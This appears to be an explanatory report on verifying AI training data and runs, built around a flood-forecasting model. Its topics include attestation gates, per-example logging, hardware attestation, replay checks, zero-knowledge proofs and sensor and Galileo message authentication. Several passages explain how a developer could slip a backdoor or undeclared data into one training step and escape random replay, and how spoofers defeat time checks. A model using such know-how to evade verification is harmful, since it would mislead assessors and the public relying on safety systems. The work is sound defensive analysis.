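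A bill of materials is easier to produce because it is mainly a list. According to the KubeCon India slides, attackers can forge such lists, and lists from different companies can leave blind spots. A dataset's name is also not enough to identify it, since two files called "river levels 2025" may differ. Trail of Bits' *Datasig* (2025) describes a tool that computes a compact fingerprint of a dataset, so software can compare the datasets in two bills of materials without having the data.

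C2PA is an industry coalition whose content credentials use the same kind of certificates as secure websites, so viewing software needs a list of certificate authorities to trust. The coalition now maintains that list as part of a conformance programme for products (C2PA, 2025). C2PA reports that version 2.3 of the specification, dated 5 January (C2PA, 2026), extended credentials to plain text documents. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* suggests giving a dataset stored in one file a single credential that contains its hash. Such a credential has the same limits as any other signed hash.

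These formats are mature enough to use, but few connect a model to its data in practice. In June 2025, OpenSSF (2025) still listed training data sources among the information it hoped to add to its model-signing format. In the abstract of a talk scheduled for 6 October 2026, one speaker claims that AI models remain entirely outside SLSA, in-toto and software bills of materials (OpenSSF, 2026). This is more plausible as a description of common practice than of the formats themselves, where it is too strong because an in-toto predicate can describe a training run.

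### Holding back models with incomplete records

Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose a way to make such records count. Before an organisation admits a model or dataset to its training or live systems, a program they call a promotion gate checks the signed claims that come with it. The training claims cover six things:

1. The datasets, with their versions or hashes and the rules for sampling from them.
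2. The training code and its configuration.
3. The software environment, including the versions of important libraries.
4. The training settings, such as the learning rate and random seeds, in hashed form.
5. The type of processor and its supporting software, also in hashed form.
6. The start and end times, a checksum of the logs, and the hashes of the resulting files.

Developers would write these claims as in-toto attestations, sign them through Sigstore, and bind them to the hash of the finished model. Six further claims concern safe use: the model's identity, its file format, any code inside it, its security scan results, its basic test results, and the permissions it needs.

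The gate can quarantine a model with a missing claim instead of rejecting it immediately. In the paper's worked example, a team downloads a model that has no signing identity and comes in a format that can run code when opened. The gate quarantines the model and reports what is missing and how to fix it, for instance by repackaging the model in a safer format. If the team then opens the model in an isolated test environment and the model tries to make unexpected network connections, the gate blocks it. The operator of a flood-warning service could reasonably be stricter and block any model whose dataset hash differs from the one in the certificate.

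This position paper offers a design and a plan for testing it, but no measurements. How many harmless models the design quarantines will matter a great deal, because engineers who face too many false alarms will start granting exceptions. Tan and colleagues accept that scanning a model's files cannot reliably detect a subtle backdoor. Their data claim also starts with a finished dataset. For the flood model, it would identify the training file but not show how the gauges collected the readings, so the developer would have to attach the agency's records.

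### Following single examples through training

*Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (Chen, Liu and Fayek, 2026) describes FG-Trac, a system that keeps records for individual examples. These records can show when a model last trained on a particular patient's scan, which a record for the whole dataset cannot. FG-Trac logs whether each example belongs to the training or test set, when the pipeline processed it, and an estimate of how it affected the model. It combines the log entries in a Merkle tree and puts the root on a blockchain. A person with permission can then request the entries for one example and check them against that root.

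The researchers measured the overhead on a standard set of small photographs and two sets of brain scans, from studies of autism (ABIDE) and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD-200).

| Dataset | Examples | Time per pass without FG-Trac | Time per pass with FG-Trac | Increase | Size of log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 | 9.31 s | 9.47 s | 1.7% | 1.20 GB |
| ABIDE | 871 | 0.53 s | 1.31 s | 148% | 1.07 GB |
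| ADHD-200 | 582 | 0.28 s | 0.83 s | 193% | 0.48 GB |

Accuracy hardly changed on any of the three, and the medical models made predictions as fast as before. The extra time for the scans came from logging each batch and storing the information needed for the influence estimates. All three training jobs were tiny, so this range of overheads may not hold for a large language model. Storage is easier to estimate. The CIFAR-10 log took about 200 bytes per image per pass, so one pass through the flood model's 224 million training readings might produce about 45 gigabytes.

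For influence, FG-Trac uses an existing method called TracInCP. A training program calculates a gradient for each example, which shows how a small change in each weight would alter the model's error on it. At several saved stages of training, or checkpoints, FG-Trac compares the gradients of two examples and adds up the results:

influence of *j* on *i* = Σ (gradient for *i* · gradient for *j*), summed over the checkpoints

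The dot means multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding the products. The total is positive if training on example *j* tends to reduce the error on example *i*, and negative if it tends to increase it. In a check on CIFAR-10, one picture of a deer had scores between 8.85 and 12.14 for the other deer pictures it helped most, and about −1.6 for some pictures of frogs, cats and horses.

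After a missed flood warning, an investigator could use such scores to look for the training readings that contributed most to the failure. This would take a lot of computation for a large archive, since tracing 100 warnings through five checkpoints and 224 million readings requires about 112 billion comparisons. The scores are also estimates, and the Merkle root shows only that nobody has changed them since FG-Trac logged them.

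FG-Trac also relies on the operator to keep logging on. If someone trains the model on an extra file with logging off, the log has no entries for that training and still passes every check. Chen and colleagues exclude this case and suggest hardware-backed attestations as a remedy.

### Valid provenance for malicious software

Even a complete and correctly signed record can describe a compromised process. In May 2026, attackers ran their own code inside the publishing system of the software project TanStack and released 84 malicious package files with valid signed provenance. The attack spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral.

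SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) explains that the attestations named the right builder, repository and workflow, because the malicious packages did come from there. A customer who accepted only packages from the expected builder would still have accepted these.

Several news reports described the packages as having Level 3 provenance, but according to SLSA, the platform reached only Level 2. A Level 3 platform would have blocked the attackers' route by preventing one build from tampering with files that another build reused. The signature was valid even though the platform fell short of Level 3, so an assessor has to check a platform's level independently. Even Level 3 does not show that the source code is harmless.

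SLSA recommends two checks that could have exposed the attack. The first is to monitor for unusual events. Both runs that published malicious packages ended with the status "failure", and an alert on such releases could have shortened the exposure by hours. The second is to have independent parties rebuild the software from the same source on their own machines. If the original system was compromised, their result should differ from the original build.

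The second check also works for data processing, since an outside team that repeated the conversion with its own software would notice if the flood developer's program had secretly lowered some peaks. It does not work for data collection, because if a technician invented the reading of 8.20 feet at a desk and signed it, the record would pass every repeatable check. Only outside evidence, such as readings from neighbouring gauges, could cast doubt on it.

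### A camera that signed an AI-generated picture

Signing cameras are meant to solve the collection problem by signing each image when they capture it. Nikon (2025) announced an image-signing service for its Z6III camera on 27 August 2025. Within days, photographer Adam Horshack found that he could use the camera's multiple-exposure mode to get a valid credential for a picture taken with an uncertified camera. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that he later got his camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane.

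Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September, suspended the service and decided to invalidate every certificate issued since the launch. Honest photographers lost their proof too, because nobody could use a credential from an affected camera to tell a genuine picture from a forged one. The suspension did not immediately stop the forgeries, because owners could keep signing pictures until they connected the camera to Nikon's online service, which would have removed the certificate.

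Revocation also had little effect at first on people who checked the pictures, because the available validation tools did not check by default whether a certificate had been revoked. The tools continued to accept Horshack's images, which failed validation when he forced the check. An assessor who relies on content credentials should therefore test the validation software with a revoked certificate before trusting its results.

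Better firmware can fix a flaw like Nikon's, but even a camera with no flaws can photograph a screen. The credential would correctly record which camera took the picture and when, but a viewer might still mistake what was on the screen for a real scene. In its guidance, the NSA quotes the warning that content credentials alone do not allow anyone to determine whether content is "true".

### Data without a usable record

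Content credentials are also easy to lose. They are usually stored inside the file, so a program that resizes a photograph and saves a new copy may drop them, and a screenshot never contains the original's credentials. A missing credential is therefore not evidence of forgery. Credentials also do little to stop someone from hiding a picture's origin, because a forger can remove a credential that identifies the picture as AI-generated.

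Developers cause some of this loss themselves when they resize images for training. They can avoid it by checking the credential at download, keeping the original file, and recording the resizing as a separate step with its own hashes.

Synthetic data, which a model or simulation generates, needs different information. Suppose the flood developer adds 5,000 artificial floods because real ones are rare. A useful record would identify the model by the hash of its weights and include the prompt or starting conditions, the settings, the random seed, and any filtering of the results. If someone later finds a backdoor in that model, the developer can find everything it generated. For a web page that a language model has rewritten, the record needs both the original address and the model. Identifying the model is harder when it is a commercial one that customers reach over the internet, because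 they cannot hash its weights and the supplier may change the model without changing its name.

For much of the older web data, the missing information may be impossible to recover. A forum post from 2009 may have passed through several collections, none of which kept its address or date. Akgül and colleagues cite a finding by the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who audit AI datasets, that licensing and attribution problems are widespread in commonly used text collections and that metadata is often ambiguous or missing. A collection whose curators did not record licences and authors is unlikely to have a reliable history of edits, although recording them would not prove that the text is accurate.

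The NSA advises developers to fill gaps in metadata from reference data and trusted third parties. Akgül and colleagues mention that language models may also help infer missing origins, though the models can invent plausible answers. In both cases, the developer should mark the result as inferred, just as it marks an interpolated river level. Otherwise, an assessor may mistake guesses for recorded origins and certify them.

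### Tracing and removing bad data

Despite these weaknesses, a signed record gives investigators a starting point. If the conversion program lowered the flood peaks and engineer A had signed a statement that it changed only the units, engineer A can be held responsible for the false statement. This should discourage insiders from lying, but it does less to deter outsiders who take over someone else's signing identity. The attestations on the malicious TanStack packages pointed to TanStack, whose developers were victims of the attack.

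Provenance records are more useful once someone has found bad data. Suppose an inspector finds that a gauge clogged with silt read 30 cm low for three years. With provenance records, the developer can find all 105,120 affected readings, the values interpolated from them and every version of the training file that contains either. Without the records, the developer might have to discard the whole archive or guess which copies were affected.

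The search should extend to the models trained on the data, but the lookup Maruseac described is still a goal. Deleting the readings from the archive does not change a model already trained on them, so the developer has to retrain the model without those readings or test whether they made its forecasts unsafe.

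## Proving which data a training run used

A developer who retrains a flood model without the silted gauge's readings can sign a statement saying so, but the signature does not show what data the training program read. The developer can sign one dataset and train on another, or train on the signed file plus undeclared data. This may be accidental or deliberate, for instance to train the model on the same floods that will later be used to test it. In every case, the archive's hash, the processing log and the hash of the finished weights remain valid, because none of them links the file to the weights.

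Repeating a training run and comparing the final weights does not prove which data the original run used. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) point out in *SciCheck* that two runs of the same procedure from different random starting weights end with different but equally valid weights. Even runs with the same starting weights can diverge, because graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in training, may add numbers in a different order each time, and rounding then gives different totals. For example, a computer that rounds to three significant digits gets 1,000 from (1,000 + 4) + 4, but 1,010 from 1,000 + (4 + 4).

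Testing the finished model for traces of a particular record is also unreliable. Akgül and colleagues cite research finding that such tests cannot dependably confirm or rule out that a developer trained on the record, particularly if the model is large.

The evidence therefore has to come from the run itself. It can be a signed report from the training machine, a replay of randomly chosen steps, or a mathematical proof of the calculation. The table's replay figures come from *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), and its last row describes a system from *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

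| Evidence | Whom the assessor must trust | Cost | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware attestation | The chip makers, whoever has physical access to the server, and whoever reviewed the training program | Suitable processors and GPUs, and some slowdown from encryption | The method sets no limit, because ordinary training code runs inside the protected machine |
| Random replay | The program that chooses and repeats the steps | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory, when replaying 1% of steps | 2.02 billion parameters |
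| Zero-knowledge proof | The mathematics and the proof software | About 250 seconds for each fine-tuning step | 13 billion parameters, fine-tuning only |

### A signed report from the training machine

A trusted execution environment is an area of a processor that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. The hardware encrypts the memory in this area with keys the operating system never has, so an administrator who controls the server's ordinary software cannot read or alter what happens inside. The hardware can also sign a report of which software it loaded. Checking this report from another computer is called remote attestation.

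The internet standards body IETF sets out the general scheme in RFC 9334. The machine under examination, the "attester", produces evidence about itself. A "verifier" compares the evidence with known good values and passes the result to a "relying party", who decides what to do. For the flood model, the attester is the training server and the relying party is the assessor, who may also act as verifier. The process could work like this:

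1. As the server starts, it hashes each piece of software before running it. Software that starts later cannot change these hashes, which engineers call measurements.
2. The training program reads the archive and computes its Merkle root from the readings as they arrive.
3. The program trains the model and hashes the finished weights.
4. The assessor sends a new random number, and the processor signs a report containing the measurements, this number, the root and the hash of the weights. The number stops the developer from sending an old report.
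5. The verifier checks that the signature leads back to the chip maker and that the measurements match the approved program.
6. The assessor compares the root in the report with the one in the certificate.

The GPU needs the same protection, or the developer could interfere with its arithmetic. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a server that combines Intel's protected virtual machines with NVIDIA's equivalent for GPUs. The server encrypts data moving between the processor and GPU, and between GPUs. The processor and the GPU each supply a signed report, and the GPU releases its encryption keys only after the reports pass verification.

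Many older GPUs lack these features, and processors alone are often too slow to train a large model. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) proposes a compromise in which the protected part of the processor keeps the model and applies the updates while an ordinary GPU does the heavy calculations. The processor then repeats a random sample of the GPU's work. This makes attestation possible on existing equipment, but the strength of the evidence for the GPU's work depends on the sample.

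A valid report shows which program started, but not what it does. If the approved code also loads a second file from the network, the report will still be valid and the root will still match, even though the model has learned from undeclared data. Someone therefore has to review the code, including its libraries. A start-up measurement also does not reveal whether an intruder later took control of the program through a bug.

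Intel and AMD design their protections mainly against hostile software. They exclude attackers who physically interfere with a running machine's memory connections, and they do not promise that the machine will stay available. They also leave software authors to deal with many of the leaks that an observer can exploit by timing a program's operations. The exclusion of physical attacks matters most here because the developer whose honesty is in question may own the server. In 2025, the TEE.fail attack used physical access to extract signing keys from Intel and AMD server processors, so a valid signature no longer proves by itself that the reported program ran in protected hardware.

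The assessor can reduce this risk by requiring the developer to train in a data centre that it neither owns nor can enter. The assessor must then also trust the data centre's operator.

### Early attempts to replay training

A second approach is to save enough of the training run for somebody to repeat parts of it. Jia and colleagues introduced proof-of-learning in 2021. The developer saves the model's weights at intervals and records which examples were used in each interval. A verifier picks some of the intervals, starts from the saved weights, trains on the recorded examples and checks whether the result is close to the next saved weights.

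Nguyen and colleagues note that later researchers found ways to forge a log that passes this check with fewer resources than honest training requires. Liu and Sharma consider the method impractical for large models because the developer has to save so many copies of the weights.

In 2023, Choi and colleagues proposed checks for proof-of-training-data. One uses the fact that a language model fits examples unusually well for a short time after training on them. If the developer says that a batch came just before a saved copy of the model, that copy should predict the batch better than an older or much later copy would. The check takes little compute, and passing it is evidence that the developer used the declared data in roughly the declared order. Passing is much weaker evidence that the developer used nothing else, because a model can show the expected pattern for every declared batch and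 still have learned from an undeclared one. In Liu and Sharma's tests, the method did not reliably detect added data.

### A record of every step

Liu and Sharma's system, Witnesses, tries to make replay cheap enough for routine use. In each training step, a program processes a batch of examples and updates the weights. The system handles the steps as follows:

1. Before training, it records hashes of the initial weights and of the code that carries out one step.
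2. Before each step, it records a hash of the batch and short fingerprints of the weights and the optimizer state, which consists of running averages that the training procedure keeps from one step to the next.
3. After the step, it records fingerprints of the new weights and optimizer state.
4. It then uses a hash of the record so far to generate a random-looking number, which decides whether to replay the step. In the tests, it replayed 1 per cent of steps.
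5. For a replay, it restores the earlier state, runs the declared code on the declared batch and compares the result with the record.
6. It signs the record together with a hash of the previous one, using a key that it replaces after every signature.

The choice of which steps to replay comes after the result is on record, so the developer cannot cheat only on steps that will escape replay. The fingerprints show whether each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced. The system also limits the size of the code, because a developer could otherwise hide undeclared data in it.

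A verifier can check the finished record without repeating the run. The record contains hashes of short passages from every batch, so the verifier can also check whether a particular document was in the declared data.

Liu and Sharma tested Witnesses on language models with between 100 million and 2 billion parameters. With Witnesses, training a 2.02-billion-parameter model split across two GPUs took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. This overhead is low for a university or a small company. The tests do not show how the system would perform in the largest runs, such as Meta's training of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, on 16,384 GPUs.

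All this recording takes place on the developer's own computers, so it needs protection against a dishonest developer. Witnesses relies on an obfuscated program, whose code is scrambled to hide its secret keys and how it works. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot imitate this program, extract its code, or modify it without invalidating the record. If that assumption fails, a developer could sign an apparently valid record of a run that never took place.

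The evidence for the assumption is thin. Liu and Sharma gave the program to an AI model, Kimi K3, and asked it to produce a valid but false record. It had not succeeded after eight hours. They did not commission a full professional audit, and they do not claim that the program is completely secure. A skilled team with a few months and a strong motive would be a much harder test. In their design, a cryptographic proof could replace the obfuscated program and remove the assumption, but they chose obfuscation for speed.

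### When only a few steps are bad

Random replay is good at catching a cheat that affects many steps but poor at catching one that affects few. A step is bad if its result differs from what the declared code and batch would have produced. If the system replays each step with 1 per cent probability, the probability that *k* bad steps all escape replay is 0.99^*k*.

| Bad steps | Chance that all escape replay |
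|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 69 | 50% |
| 250 | 8% |
| 299 | 5% |
| 500 | 0.7% |

Suppose the flood developer trains on 1,024 readings per step, so that one pass through the 224 million training readings takes about 219,000 steps. The developer declares the genuine archive but secretly trains on the 2,803 false readings that hide 116 floods. In random order, the false readings would fall in nearly 2,800 different steps, and the chance that a spot check of the steps would miss them all is less than one in a trillion. If the developer packs them into three steps, the chance rises to 97 per cent.

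A language model's training steps are larger. The 250 poisoned documents in the experiment by Souly and colleagues contained 420,000 tokens, which would fit into a single step of many large training runs. The backdoor may be weaker if all the poisoned documents are in one step. But a developer could instead replace the weights with others that it trained elsewhere on undeclared data. Under Liu and Sharma's definition, this is one bad step, however different the new weights are.

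Liu and Sharma present their weight fingerprints, which they call sketches, as a defence against cheating by changing only a few weights. To make a sketch, the system multiplies each row of weights by a fixed set of random patterns and hashes the resulting measurements. If the sketch takes 21 measurements of a row of 2,048 weights, for example, a developer can keep all 21 the same only by leaving the row alone or altering at least 22 of its weights.

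This makes it harder to hide a change to a few *weights*, but it does not help when the change affects only a few *steps*. If nobody replays a step, the sketch describes whatever weights the trainer produced, and there is no correct sketch to compare it with. The paper's own bound for a step with altered weights confirms this:

chance of escape ≤ 1 − *p* × *G* / *N*

Here *p* is the probability of replay, *N* is the number of model weights, and *G* is the minimum number of weights that a change must alter to stay hidden from the sketch. (The paper adds a negligible term for the chance of breaking the hash function.) Because *G* cannot exceed *N*, the bound never falls below 1 − *p*. At 1 per cent replay, the guaranteed chance of catching a single bad step is therefore at most 1 per cent.

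In the worst case, where a hidden change affects one row of the 2.02-billion-parameter model and *G* is 22, the guaranteed chance of catching it is about one in nine billion. Over 500 such steps, it rises only to about one in 18 million. An ordinary poisoned batch would be easier to catch, since it changes weights throughout the model and would fail any replay. Liu and Sharma tried to construct hidden changes to a 100-million-parameter model and found none that meaningfully altered its output without changing the sketch. The practical risk from a single bad step is therefore closer to the 99 per cent in the table than to the worst case, though 99 per cent is still a high risk.

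Their experiments do not test this weakness. They report near-certain detection of any meaningful amount of poisoning, but they spread the undeclared data evenly over the run, which gives the system the most chances to find it.

They also argue that a developer could not retry until every bad step escapes detection, because if the verifier replays 1 per cent of steps, this would take 100 full training runs on average. But a developer with a single bad step would need only 1.01 attempts on average. The better protection is the paper's rule that the verifier registers one attempt for each run's single-use number and treats an abandoned run as a failure.

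Replaying more steps would help, but to have a 95 per cent chance of catching a single bad step, the system would have to replay 95 per cent of all steps, which takes nearly as much compute as a second training run. An assessor can reasonably accept a 1 per cent replay rate as evidence that the developer did not train on a different archive throughout, but it is poor evidence that no one inserted a backdoor in a single step.

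### Replay on the verifier's own computer

In SciCheck, a system by Nguyen and colleagues, the verifier repeats parts of the training run on another machine, so the check does not depend on a tamper-proof program on the developer's machine. The developer first publishes a blueprint that fixes the dataset, the model's design and the training settings. During the run, the developer saves the weights at the start and end of every 50-step segment, lists the examples used, and publishes a Merkle root of these files after each pass through the data. The verifier then picks ten segments at random, repeats them, and measures how far the resulting weights are from the saved ones.

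The verifier also trains a reference model and compares statistics from the two runs, such as the size of the weight updates. This comparison is meant to expose suspicious runs without using any saved weights.

The researchers tested SciCheck on three kinds of small model, which classified physics data, told cats from dogs, or reconstructed handwritten digits. The largest had about 500,000 parameters, roughly 1/4,000 as many as the largest model Liu and Sharma tested. SciCheck rejected every run in which the trainer had corrupted the training data or tampered with the updates. Every segment of those runs was bad, so any segment drawn for checking would expose the cheating.

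SciCheck did worse when the trainer skipped part of the run and invented the records. With 10 per cent of the run invented, it accepted between 31 and 47 per cent of the dishonest runs, depending on the type of model. The expected rate is about 35 per cent, because the probability that ten drawn segments all miss the invented part is 0.9^10. Drawing 29 segments would cut the rate to 5 per cent. Comparing statistics did not help because the forgers had copied theirs from genuine training, and the detectors did little better than chance.

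A single altered segment, such as one that plants a backdoor, would usually go undetected, because the ten draws would include it only 1.5 to 12 per cent of the time.

Rounding can also let a trainer cheat, because the verifier has to tolerate small differences between the original segment and the repeated one. The cat-and-dog model sometimes needed a large tolerance, and in one case a segment passed even though the trainer had computed only 35 of its 50 steps. Developers can avoid most of this problem by forcing GPUs to add numbers in a fixed order. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) report in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that this takes 1.6 to 8.2 per cent more time for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs.

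SciCheck as published also does not check that the segments form one continuous run ending in the submitted model, so a developer could supply genuine segments from one run and submit the model from another. Nguyen and colleagues say that comparing the hash at the end of each segment with the hash at the start of the next would close this gap, and an assessor should insist on that comparison.

Verification takes 1.5 to 2.3 times as much compute as retraining the model once. Most of that compute goes to the reference model, while repeating the ten segments took less than 1.5 seconds. Because the repeated segments provided nearly all the useful evidence in the tests, a verifier might do better to use the compute to repeat more segments.

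### Proofs that keep the data secret

Replay usually requires the developer to show somebody the data and the weights, or to trust a program with them. A zero-knowledge proof removes this need by letting one party convince another that a calculation on private data gave a stated result, without revealing the data.

*Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel and colleagues, 2023) defined these proofs for machine learning. The developer first publishes commitments to the dataset and the model. A commitment, somewhat like a hash, fixes the data without revealing it. The developer then proves that running the declared procedure on the committed dataset produced the committed model. For the flood model, the assessor could verify this without seeing the readings or the weights.

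The training procedure usually remains visible. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that the verifier needs the procedure to check the proof, although companies often treat it as a trade secret.

Such proofs are possible because checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Most of a training step consists of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose a developer claims that C is the product of A and B, each with 4,096 rows and columns. Repeating the calculation would take about 69 billion multiplications of individual numbers. The verifier can instead choose a random column of numbers *r*, multiply B by *r*, multiply A by the result, and check whether the answer equals C times *r*. This takes about 50 million multiplications, and a wrong C would almost certainly fail.

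Liao and colleagues use a more elaborate test of this kind, called sumcheck, which works without revealing the matrices. For neural network operations that are not simple additions and multiplications, the developer proves that each pair of input and output values appears in a public table of correct answers.

Producing a proof of training takes the developer far more work than checking it takes the verifier. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, a system from 2024, needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of the image classifier VGG-11. An earlier system, *zkDL* (2023), is faster for small networks. Liu and Sharma cite less than a second per step for a network with 10 million parameters.

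Researchers have handled larger models by proving only the fine-tuning. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones, so there is less to prove. The table compares the published proving speeds and shows how long the proofs for a 10,000-step run would take if proving time grew in proportion to the number of steps.

| System | What it proves | Time to prove one step | Time for 10,000 steps |
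|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | Full training of VGG-11 | About 15 minutes | 104 days |
| Liao and colleagues | LoRA fine-tuning of a 13-billion-parameter model | About 250 seconds | 29 days |
| Akgül and colleagues | LoRA fine-tuning on 2,048 tokens | 16.8 to 31.2 seconds | 2 to 4 days |

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues are the source of the 250-second figure, which applies to one small batch on an NVIDIA A100 GPU.

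The system built by Akgül and colleagues comes closest to what a data assessor needs. It commits to the dataset in a Merkle tree and proves that each batch was sampled from it under a declared rule. It can also enforce a quota, such as a maximum share of examples from one source. It combines the proofs for all the steps into a single proof of about 4 to 6 megabytes, which a verifier can check in less than a fifth of a second.

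The paper's results need independent confirmation before anyone relies on them. Its several paragraphs on Wi-Fi sensing, keystroke eavesdropping and handwriting recognition have little to do with fine-tuning and do not inspire confidence in the rest.

A proof of fine-tuning covers only the data used for fine-tuning, not the data behind the original weights.

Proof systems of this kind work with exact whole numbers, whereas GPUs round as they go, so the developer has to prove a slightly different calculation from the one GPUs normally perform. Akgül and colleagues trained with simplified arithmetic to make the two match. The resulting models had 2 to 3 per cent higher perplexity, meaning they predicted text slightly less well.

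### Proofs of training that leave out the data

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) separates proofs that cover every training step from proofs that concern only a property of the finished model. The name "proof of training" can mislead an assessor about which kind a method provides. Liang and colleagues' zkLLMPoT is short for "zero knowledge proof of training", but it concerns only a property of the finished model.

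In one protocol, the developer commits to the finished weights before the auditor chooses test passages, so the developer cannot adjust the model to suit the test. The developer then proves how well the committed model predicts those passages. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the proof took 131 seconds for the operations that the prototype covers, and the verifier needed less than half a second. The proof does not involve the training run, so the time does not depend on the run's length.

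This is useful evidence of what a hidden model can do, but not of which data the developer used, since a model trained on an undeclared archive could get the same score.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that proofs of the training run could eventually work for the largest models. In their design, the developer commits to the dataset before training and publishes Merkle roots of intermediate results at every step. Independent devices record the traffic between the machines, so the developer cannot fabricate a run. An auditor then challenges selected steps, and the developer proves in zero knowledge that each one followed from the committed data and weights. The proof would use the GPU's rounded arithmetic.

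They estimate that this would add about 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training a model the size of Llama 3.1. An earlier estimate for existing methods was about 500,000 times the work of training. Nobody has built the system. They list 13 unsolved problems and expect a working prototype to take about three years. Auditors would challenge only a sample of steps, so a developer who cheated in one step would again have a good chance of escaping detection.

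### Declared data can still be poisoned

All these methods start from the declared dataset. If someone falsified readings before the developer computed the archive's root, the protected server would still report the expected root, every replayed step would match, and a zero-knowledge proof of the whole run would pass.

The initial weights can cause the same problem. Liu and Sharma assume that a verifier who has these weights could tell by inspecting them whether a trainer had hidden large amounts of undeclared information in them. That is plausible if the weights are freshly generated random numbers, which the verifier can regenerate from the same seed, but doubtful if they come from a pretrained model, which may already contain a backdoor.

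An assessor who receives only a zero-knowledge proof cannot check the readings for implausible values. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a partial remedy called ZkAudit. The developer first proves that the committed model was trained on the committed dataset. Auditors can later request a calculation on the hidden data and receive the result with a proof that it is correct. The flood assessor might ask how many readings exceed each town's danger mark and compare the counts with the emergency service's own records of past floods. This would reveal a shortage of high readings without the assessor seeing the archive, but only if the assessor thought to check for one.

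## Checking the data a system receives while it runs

The forecasting server has to check new river levels as they arrive, because the certificate for the flood archive does not cover them. It must accept or refuse each reading within minutes, while the reading is still fresh enough to use. If it refuses one, it has to forecast without knowing how high the river is.

### One reading from gauge 217

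Suppose a gauge sends a message containing its identity (gauge 217), a sequence number (48,211), the time (14:15), the level (2.62) and the unit (metres). A chip in the gauge signs all five fields together, so nobody can attach the signature to a different level or time. The server then makes six checks.

| Check | The server accepts the reading if | What it catches | What can still get through |
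|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Its list of keys includes one for gauge 217 | A device that nobody registered | A registered gauge that someone has moved |
| Signature | The signature matches all five fields | A level changed on the way | A wrong level that the gauge signed |
| Sequence number | The number is higher than 48,210, the last one accepted | A second copy of an old message | A genuine message that someone held back |
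| Time | The reading is no more than 20 minutes old | A delayed message | An old message, if the server's clock is wrong |
| Plausibility | The level is between 0 and 6 m and within 1 m of the previous one | A broken sensor that reports 40 m | A false level within the limits |
| Neighbours | The level is within 30 cm of what the gauges upstream suggest | One false gauge | Several gauges falsified consistently |

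An attacker who cannot forge a signature can still replay an old message. They could record the gauge's signed reading of 1.10 m on a dry day and send it again during a flood. The signature is genuine, but the sequence number is too low and the timestamp is too old. The server needs to check both, because an attacker who blocks the connection for five hours and then delivers the messages in order passes the sequence check, and one who sends the same message twice within 20 minutes passes the time check.

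Genuine readings can also fail these checks. If a gauge loses its count in a power cut and starts again from 1, the server will reject all its readings until a technician resets the number. The reset procedure also needs protection, because it switches off one of the defences against replay. Someone who knows the river needs to set the plausibility limits, because a limit of 1 m per 15 minutes may suit a broad lowland river but reject a real flood wave in a narrow valley.

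### How Galileo authenticates its navigation messages

A gauge that reports to a single server could share a secret key with it instead of using signatures. The gauge would send each message with a message authentication code, a short value computed from the message and the key, and the server would recompute the code and check that they match. Anyone who can check such a code can also forge one, so this simple arrangement does not work for a public broadcast.

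Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, avoids the problem by keeping each key secret until it is no longer useful to a forger. A navigation receiver measures how long signals take to arrive from several satellites, and it also needs a message with each satellite's orbit and clock corrections. In spoofing, an attacker broadcasts counterfeit signals so that receivers compute a false position or time. Galileo's defence is Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA), which became operational on 24 July 2025.

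An ordinary signature would fit badly into the signal. Fernandez-Hernandez (2025), in *Galileo OSNMA*, gives the available space as 40 bits every two seconds. A common 64-byte signature would fill that space for nearly 26 seconds, and losing any part of it would spoil the whole. OSNMA instead sends 40-bit codes, called tags, and uses a protocol called TESLA:

1. The operator picks a random key and hashes it repeatedly to make a long chain of keys. It signs the last one, the root key.
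2. The satellites use the keys in reverse order, starting next to the root. Anyone can hash a released key to get the earlier ones, but nobody can work out the next.
3. A satellite broadcasts its orbit and clock data over 30 seconds.
4. During the next 30 seconds, it broadcasts a tag computed from that data and a key that is still secret.
5. During the 30 seconds after that, it broadcasts the key.
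6. The receiver hashes the key until it reaches the root key or another key it has already verified. It then recomputes the tag. If the two tags match, the data came from Galileo unaltered.

Someone who guesses a tag has about one chance in 1.1 trillion of being right. A forger who waits for the key can compute a correct tag, but by then the receiver should treat that key as out of date. The receiver can detect this only if it knows the time from another source. According to Fernandez-Hernandez, its clock must be accurate to between 30 and 300 seconds. Receivers with poor clocks can use slower tags, whose keys follow 330 seconds later.

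Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation*, tested how two commercial and two open-source receivers depend on their reference time. By falsifying that time, they got the receivers to accept old or forged signals as authentic without breaking the cryptography. An assessor should therefore ask where a receiver gets its time and whether anyone could tamper with that source.

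Because the keys are delayed, a receiver also has to wait for its first authenticated position. The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) gives the times below, within which 95 per cent of starts should succeed.

| What the receiver has when it starts | Normal tags | Slow tags |
|---|---|---|
| The public key and a verified root key | 130 seconds | 460 seconds |
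| The public key only | 300 seconds | 520 seconds |
| Neither | Up to 6 hours | Up to 6 hours |

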